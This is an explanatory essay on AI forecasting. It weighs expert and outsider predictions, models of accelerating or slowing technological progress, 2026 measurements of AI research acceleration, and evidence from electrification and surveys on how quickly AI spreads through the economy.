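The old predictions about AI broadly fit this research. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, compared with 27 for non-experts. The two groups may still have differed in accuracy, since spread doesn't measure how close predictions are to the truth. But if forecasters had been learning from shared evidence, their predictions might have converged over time, and they showed no sign of doing so.

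In one famous case, the experts with better credentials made the worse prediction. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, included some of the most qualified people alive, such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Hubert Dreyfus, who was outside the field, argued in 1965 that early successes in AI would lead to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He was right, although Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth group would have seemed more reliable by any reasonable measure. One case doesn't show that outsiders are usually right, and Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend trusting them. They advise experts to break a problem into parts and to rely more on explicit models than on judgement.

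People who predict how AI systems will score on next year's tests now get fairly quick feedback, because companies release new systems every few months, and some of these forecasters have built up a record in tournaments. Nobody has had such practice at predicting how a society responds to machines that can do most jobs. Even economists have forecast growth only in economies where people did nearly all the thinking. AI researchers therefore deserve more trust when they predict what AI will soon be able to do than when they predict how it will transform society.

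### What a motive can show

It is easy to find a motive for almost any view of AI. Staff at AI companies gain when investors expect a lot from the technology, and groups that raise money to prevent a catastrophe need donors to think one is possible. Academics known for criticising hype would be embarrassed if the hype proved justified. These motives don't show who is right. Andreessen himself writes that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives, and that we should judge their arguments on their merits. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* gives much the same advice from the other side of the debate, and treats explanations of why experts disagree as an afterthought.

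Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something. Anyone can check the reasoning in a published forecast, but only insiders can see how well an unreleased model works. Suppose an employee with shares in an AI company says that rapid progress is coming, and would be 90% likely to say this if it were true and 60% likely if it were false. Someone who had thought rapid progress 30% likely should then raise that estimate to about 39%. If the speaker were instead a disinterested witness with the same knowledge, who would be 90% likely to say it if it were true but only 10% likely if it were false, the estimate should rise to about 79%.

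The employee's interest makes the statement weaker evidence, but not evidence for the opposite view. That interest also gives governments a reason to want outside evaluators such as METR to check such statements from inside AI companies.

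## Whether technological progress speeds up, holds steady or slows

METR's checks inside Anthropic concern the part of the dispute that measurement can do most to settle. Fisher and Severini ask whether innovation will outpace bottlenecks. Economists put a similar question in measurable form by asking whether each doubling of what technology can do takes more time than the last, the same time or less.

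### From coal to Kurzweil

Henry Adams based his prediction of endless progress on a "Law of Acceleration", which he derived in 1904 from the growth of coal output and later extended to human thought. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching a "singularity", after which human affairs couldn't continue as we know them. Vernor Vinge later explained how this could happen through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

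Kurzweil's version is harder to refute because he accepts the skeptics' point that any single technology follows an S-curve. In his account, a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from single transistors. Each builds on the ones before it and improves faster. As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil thinks this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to exponential growth overall, which he calls the law of accelerating returns.

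Kurzweil can therefore accept that computer chips, or large language models, will one day level off. Theodore Modis objects instead that the whole series may itself be an S-curve. In the 2000s he found that an S-curve fitted a list of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet about as well as an exponential did. The S-curve put the fastest change close to the present.

The two men disagree mainly about whether a successor technology will always be ready in time. Kurzweil's law assumes that one will, and the history of computing supports this assumption, but the history of other industries does not. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, because nothing that airlines could afford to run replaced the subsonic jet.

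### Why early data can't separate the curves

Suppose two technologies start at 1. One doubles every period forever. The other grows at almost the same rate at first but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows an S-curve with a ceiling of a million.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
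| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |

After five periods, the exponential and the S-curve with the lower ceiling differ by 3%. If measurements can be wrong by 10%, nobody could tell the two curves apart until about the seventh period, when the S-curve can double only about three more times. With the higher ceiling, even ten periods of perfect data would still look exponential.

Early data can rule out a ceiling just above the current level, but not one further up. A forecaster who fits an S-curve at this stage is largely guessing the ceiling, as Modis did with internet use. Fitting an exponential instead means guessing that there is no ceiling. To do better, a forecaster has to know what drives the growth and what could stop it.

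### Growth over thousands of years

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that more people have more ideas, which improve technology and so feed more people, who have still more ideas. If this is right, the growth rate should rise with population, making growth faster than exponential. Kremer found that this was roughly true from prehistory until about the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas cut regions off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and if he was right, those with more people should have advanced further. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania.

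Robin Hanson, also an economist, saw jumps in the history that Kremer saw as a smooth curve. His *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides it into hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate was fairly steady within each period and rose roughly a hundredfold from one to the next. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double in days. The evidence for this is weak, as Hanson said, because it consists of two earlier jumps.

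David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted an equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the median projection, output became infinite in 2047. Since that can't happen, Roodman took it as a sign that the economy could become unstable rather than as a forecast for 2047. Growth since the 1970s has been slower than the equation predicted.

Kremer's loop explains the slowdown because it depends on prosperity increasing the population, and in the twentieth century richer families began to have fewer children. Those who expect a new acceleration argue that AI could restart the loop, because a company can use money to add AI researchers much faster than parents can raise children who become researchers.

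Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of population and output before modern times are little better than guesses. Without them, the remaining data fit another account about as well, in which growth was slow and fairly flat for thousands of years and then rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel's criticism weakens Roodman's curve most, because the curve depends on steady acceleration across the whole period. It weakens Hanson's argument less, since one large jump is enough to show that growth rates can change, though not to predict when another jump will come.

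### The idea-production equation

Growth economists describe research with a short equation:

**new ideas per year = c × L^λ × A^φ**

Here L is research effort and A is the stock of ideas, which for AI can represent software efficiency. The constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they provide better tools and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

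Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × L^λ × A^(φ−1). If L never changes and φ is below 1, growth slows toward zero. If the number of human researchers rises by a steady percentage each year, growth can stay steady even though every discovery takes more work. This is roughly what rich countries have experienced.

A company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast, once its software is twice as efficient. L then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). Growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1, holds steady if it equals 1, and slows if it is less than 1. In the table, the first doubling of A takes a year in each case.

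| λ + φ | What happens to growth | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Fades | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | Stays steady | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Explodes | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

In the last case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years. Something would have to stop the process before then, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be. But the superintelligence view requires only a few more doublings than people are prepared for.

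The table also shows how careful people can look at the same laboratory and expect very different futures. The sums 0.8 and 1.2 are close. After one doubling, the next takes 1.15 years with a sum of 0.8 and 0.87 years with a sum of 1.2, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data.

### Whether falling research productivity counts against acceleration

The best-known evidence for a slowdown comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and find that it halves about every 13 years in the US economy. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

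This shows that φ is below 1, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Once AI multiplies the researchers, the sum of φ and λ would have to be below 1 to rule one out, and this evidence doesn't show whether it is. The important figure is how much research productivity falls each time A doubles, not each year. If λ is 1 and every doubling of A also doubles the research effort, growth speeds up as long as productivity falls by less than half per doubling.

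Bloom and colleagues' figures fall on both sides of this line. Research productivity in chips fell by nearly 7% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. But chips improved so quickly that each doubling of chip density reduced research productivity by only about 13%. In the US economy, each doubling of A reduced it to about an eighth of its previous level. With λ at 1, φ is about 0.8 for chips and about −2.1 for the economy. So if the number of AI researchers had grown in proportion to chip density, progress in chips would have accelerated explosively, whereas if it had grown in proportion to A, growth in the whole economy would have slowed toward zero.

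Nobody knows φ for AI software with any precision. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied several kinds of software and got estimates on both sides of the threshold, with wide margins of error. Falling research productivity is a good reason to doubt that an explosion is certain, but not a reason to rule one out.

A slower feedback loop could speed up progress even if new ideas quickly become much harder to find. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, the economy can multiply its machine researchers by building factories and chips as well as by improving software. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) found that many standard growth models then predict world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

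In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to this idea, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but also that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. A loop that runs through factories and power stations would take longer to get going than one that runs on software alone.

### Scarce compute

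Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This makes λ 0.55 in the idea-production equation. If the stock of chips is fixed, an explosion then requires φ to be above 0.45, whereas if λ were 1, φ would only need to be above zero.

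Even this may overstate the case for superintelligence. In the model, labour can replace compute without limit, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one chip would still make progress. But if some ideas can only be tested by training a large model, extra researchers will soon be waiting for compute. The best reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. That is true up to a point, but nobody knows how far it goes.

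OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the queue for chips is already long. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the share of chips running one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto those chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

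### How fast AI research is moving in 2026

The most direct evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. METR based the public part of its case on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

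METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on that point.

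Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could be read as showing a steady rate of progress with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived. Including unreleased models makes the trend look like a real acceleration. The distinction matters because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a feedback loop brings each successive milestone forward by more.

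Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that doubled progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, and more training compute is the other. If each used to supply half, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
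2. Labour is only one input to better software, and experiments are the other. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weaker support than it seems. METR (2026) thought a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's early 2025 experiment, for example, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI systems are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

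The tenfold figure also depends on the exponent Cotra chose, so it can't be used to check that exponent. With Tadepalli's 0.55, the range in the second step would be about 3.5 to 7.4.

Tadepalli objects instead to METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, a company can double its progress by multiplying labour by 3.5, or by doubling both labour and compute. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's direct share below half.

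For the feedback loop, gains from better software are very different from gains from more compute, even if one credits AI with both because it led the company to buy the compute. Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers in an afternoon, but more compute requires chips that somebody has to manufacture, pay for and power.

A small experiment avoids some of these problems by measuring time directly. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with a single task that was unusually easy to score. It doesn't show how much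 either model helps compared with no AI, or whether a model helps people choose which script is worth speeding up.

### What AI still can't do in research

The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up could become the bottleneck. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of a researcher's work ten times faster and doesn't change the rest. The whole job then takes 28% as long as before, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did those four-fifths instantly, the remaining fifth would limit the speed-up to five times.

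OpenAI's figures show that AI agents help with some research tasks more than others. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company's agents completed without help about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs but failed in 75% when they wrote complex code for running models.

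According to the September report, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August. High-level planning was a minimal part of what they wrote, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

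So far, these results fit both views. People who expect bottlenecks can point to agents' weakness at planning, and people who expect an explosion can point to the rising share of tasks agents can do. The evidence would favor the bottleneck view if agents became excellent at everything except planning and progress still didn't speed up much further.

### Whether anyone can measure a rate of progress in AI

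In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that claims about the speed of AI progress need a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. No such scale exists for AI. Benchmarks can usually show that one system is better than another, but not by how much.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows why it is hard to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then tested AI systems on the same tasks. In 2025 the best systems had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On a scale of doublings, going from one minute to two counts the same as going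 from one hour to two. On a scale of minutes, the later step is sixty times as large. The same data therefore form a straight line on the first scale and a steep curve on the second, and there is no way to tell from the data which scale tracks ability.

There are also doubts about the data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. The problem is likely to get worse, since timing experts on a task of several weeks costs far more than timing them on a one-hour task. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concede in the full title that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

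Lewis's objection applies fully to AECI, so "twice as fast" partly reflects how Anthropic built its index. The objection applies much less to measures in natural units, such as hours of work saved or the compute needed to reach a given result. The idea-production equation needs only such units, so researchers could answer the question about feedback without agreeing on a scale of intelligence, though they would still have to choose which results count.

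### Which parameters the measurements inform

The 2026 measurements are most informative about L. AI has clearly raised effective research effort at the leading companies, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and the larger estimates depend on a model.

They give little information about λ. Both Cotra and Tadepalli assumed a value close to a half. A company could estimate it by giving similar teams different amounts of AI help or compute and comparing their results. The leading companies may already have data that would help, but they have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

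They leave φ almost entirely open, because one year of faster progress is too short to show how quickly the easy ideas run out. We will learn more from a second measurement. Cotra points out that research labour has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice its old rate. If AI researchers keep multiplying and progress settles at twice the old rate, ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as AI adds researchers. If it climbs to four times the old rate without a matching increase in compute, AI is adding researchers faster than ideas are getting harder to find. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of compounding gains would bring superintelligence within a year, but that extrapolation assumes a value for φ, which is still largely unknown.

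No measurement provides evidence about the ceiling on technological progress. The measurements also don't show how quickly the rest of the economy would adopt what the laboratories produce, which is a separate question.

### Where the forecasters part

Even researchers who expect fast progress can name reasons why it might stall. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked Beren Millidge, Charlie O'Neill and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, what the most likely explanation would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, gives their answers.

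Millidge thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to carry over from simulations to the real world. Schulman suspected that poor judgement would keep holding models back. Each new model amazes people until they start to notice its poor judgement, and that cycle may repeat more often than anyone expects. O'Neill's answer comes closest to the argument between Kurzweil and Modis. He said Moore's law looks smooth but depended on many separate breakthroughs. If today's methods level off, AI will need a new one, and today's AI may be unable to invent it. All three still found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years.

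The debate of 27 November between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Patel, the host, had expected more disagreement. Both men thought the gap between their figures wasn't huge, and that a serious plan was needed at either probability. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw a single result that was four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't.

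Erdil's reasons for a slower forecast go back several years and mostly concern λ and compute. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he doubted that self-improving software could cause an explosion, because research also needs experiments and data, which don't automatically grow with the number of researchers. This helps explain why he gives an early explosion a one-in-five chance but has a median of 2040 for full automation. If the fast software loop fails, progress depends on the slower one that runs through chips, factories and robots.

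Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Even if Erdil is right, the explosion could still come in 2028. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo should become somewhat less confident, but the result would be only weak evidence about φ unless the companies also publish how much their number of AI researchers had grown by then.

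## How fast new abilities change society

Even if AI research speeds up as Kokotajlo expects, hospitals, law firms and factories still have to put the results to use. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will take decades however good the technology gets, mainly because earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Their opponents reply that AI can spread in ways no earlier technology could.

### Four stages and their speed limits

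Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which studies how new practices spread through society. In slides for a World Bank talk on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives each of the four stages its own measure of progress and obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
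| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much a product helps its users | Making it reliable, and learning from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. A model that passes the bar exam has done well on a benchmark, but a lawyer's daily work consists of other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example, quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply, of a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

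Adaptation is the least predictable stage because no user can complete it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work influenced this framework, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains lasting power less by inventing a general-purpose technology first than by spreading it through its whole economy.

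### Why factories took forty years to electrify

The best-known case of slow diffusion is the electric motor. Before electric motors, most factories took their power from a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

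Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Factories finally moved to unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and there were no shafts.

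Unit drive saved some energy, but its main benefit was a more flexible factory layout. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright explain that walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Firms could also arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without shutting down the others.

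The table shows how long this took, using Devine's figures. Labour productivity means output per hour worked in manufacturing, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Share from steam | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 |

Labour productivity rose by 28% in the two decades to 1919 and by 72% in the following decade. Electric motors already supplied half of all factory power when the surge began, so the gains came after the technology had become common. David and Wright find the same acceleration in total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major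 industry groups, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

David and Wright think the delay was mostly financial. The old factories still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them for a better layout. Electricity also remained fairly expensive until about 1914–17, when large power stations began to replace factories' own generators. That change was partly political, because utilities had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants and designed them around the motor.

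### Why productivity can dip before it rises

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a general mechanism behind delays like this, which they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in things that official statistics mostly miss, such as retraining and new ways of organising work. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and output falls to 90 when the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the value of the new design, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the full workforce later makes 120 units a day with the new design, measured productivity rises to 20% above where it began, and the dip and climb look like a J on a graph.

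Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, made a similar argument about computers. He wanted to explain a puzzle the economist Robert Solow described in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David argued that computers needed new skills, organisations, regulations and habits, which typically take decades to put in place. Meanwhile, firms would waste some of their investment on ideas that led nowhere. He thought enthusiasts suffered from "technological presbyopia", a long-sightedness that let them see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead.

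The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because a dip may or may not be followed by a surge. David himself warned that no market mechanism guarantees the gains. One way to tell which is more likely is to look for hidden investment. A firm that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its procedures may have something valuable that isn't counted in the statistics, but one that has only bought chatbot subscriptions probably doesn't.

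### Whether AI can skip the wait

AI has spread quickly among professionals, often without their employers' involvement. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think this is because an office worker needs only a web browser to use it, whereas a factory owner adopting electricity in 1900 needed wiring, motors and eventually a new building. They cite surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. The share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees in another survey used it at least several times a week. They predicted in 2025 that these figures would never be lower.

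Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two pay too much attention to cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest adopters will set the pace. The critics also argue that organisations can adopt AI with little reorganisation because it resembles a person in some ways, so lawyers, for example, can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

Unlike electric motors, AI could also help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems and train the staff. If strong AGI arrives, it may spread even if slow organisations don't adapt, because new companies staffed mostly by AI could take their customers. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the comparison with electricity, since David and Wright trace much of the delay in electrification to old factories that were still worth keeping.

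The argument applies less well where the law decides who may compete. A start-up can't set up a rival air traffic control system, and a new hospital or bank needs a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is entering an economy where earlier technologies have already sped up whatever was easy to speed up. The bottlenecks that remain often come from regulation or other outside constraints. In competitive fields such as law, the gains from faster work can also cancel out, because lawyers on both sides may write more.

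Their main answer to the adoption figures is that access is not the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on a given day. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The gap between that and the 76% figure shows how much measured adoption depends on what a survey asks.

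Narayanan and Kapoor also reject a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Facebook was of little use until people's friends had joined, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it feels much faster because people now have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it. The high price of a computer used to delay that decision for years.

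The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance. Most people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a good point about influence, since one important decision can matter more than a thousand hours of routine drafting. It is less persuasive about economic growth, because a tool that people use for a few minutes a week can raise total output only if those minutes replace a lot of work.

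### Use, hours and results in 2026

Surveys report very different adoption rates partly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the workforce worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be roughly right because adoption is highest among firms with at least 250 employees, which make up less than 1% of US firms but employ 56% of workers.

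The next table shows AI use, time saved and effects separately. Its business figures come from a fortnightly Census Bureau survey, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The figures on workers' use come from Allen. The hours saved come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

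| Measure (US) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI for anything in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Workers who use generative AI at work at all | 31% (November 2024) | 41% (November 2025) |
| Workers who used it at work every day in the past week | 9% (November 2024) | 12% (November 2025) |
| Share of all work hours that workers say it saved | 1.6% (early 2025) | 2.2% (early 2026) |
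| Businesses saying AI changed their number of employees in the past six months | 5.4% (winter 2023–24) | 4.3% (winter 2025–26) |

Business adoption of AI is rising steadily. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it reached 37% in the spring, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and about 41% by October, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Willison explains that the series has two breaks because the Bureau changed its questions. In November 2025 it broadened them from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the figures. In October 2026 it renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in its questions to comply with a presidential order. The new name seems to have made little difference, since Kent Applied lists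 25.0% for the period ending 1 November.

Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, firms' plans last winter implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and almost exactly that share were using it in July. So far adoption has neither stalled nor taken off unexpectedly. It is also narrow, as 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

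The figures on how much people use AI favour Narayanan and Kapoor. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

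Intensity of use is also the fairer basis for a comparison with electricity, because Devine's table shows how much of the factories' power came from motors, not how many factories owned one. The closest equivalent for AI is its share of working time. Narayanan and Kapoor put that share at 0.5–3.5% of US work hours in August 2024, when 40% of adults were already using generative AI. By this measure, AI had not yet reached the level of electric motors in 1899. But it reached its 2024 share within two years of ChatGPT's release, whereas motors took about 16 years to reach 5%.

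The estimate of hours saved is small but growing. 2.2% of a 40-hour week is about 52 minutes. If workers had used all the time they saved to produce more, the past year's increase in time saved would have added about half a percentage point to labour productivity growth. That would be a large contribution from one technology, but ordinary fluctuations in the statistics could easily hide it. Workers may also overestimate the savings, as the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment did, or spend the time on something else.

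In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which would be a very shallow J-curve. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

The Census Bureau's employment figures appear to show even less change, with 95.7% of businesses reporting none, but most of those businesses weren't using AI. If only AI users reported changes, about a quarter of them saw one, split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This estimate is uncertain because in the earlier survey more businesses reported an effect on employment than reported using AI, so some respondents were probably guessing.

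Differences between countries suggest that access is no longer the main constraint. Europeans can use much the same AI products as Americans, but *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in adoption between the US and Europe and within Europe. Differences in workers and types of firm explain an important part of these gaps. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI. This fits the view that organisations determine how quickly AI is adopted, though well-managed firms may have more work that suits AI.

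### More code, few more releases

AI has gone furthest in the software industry, which also leaves an unusually good record of each step from writing code to shipping a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. Because many people who now seem not to use AI use it privately, they compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

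The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Later agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and the newest, autonomous agents, can complete a whole task on their own. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer, and 180% when autonomous agents were added.

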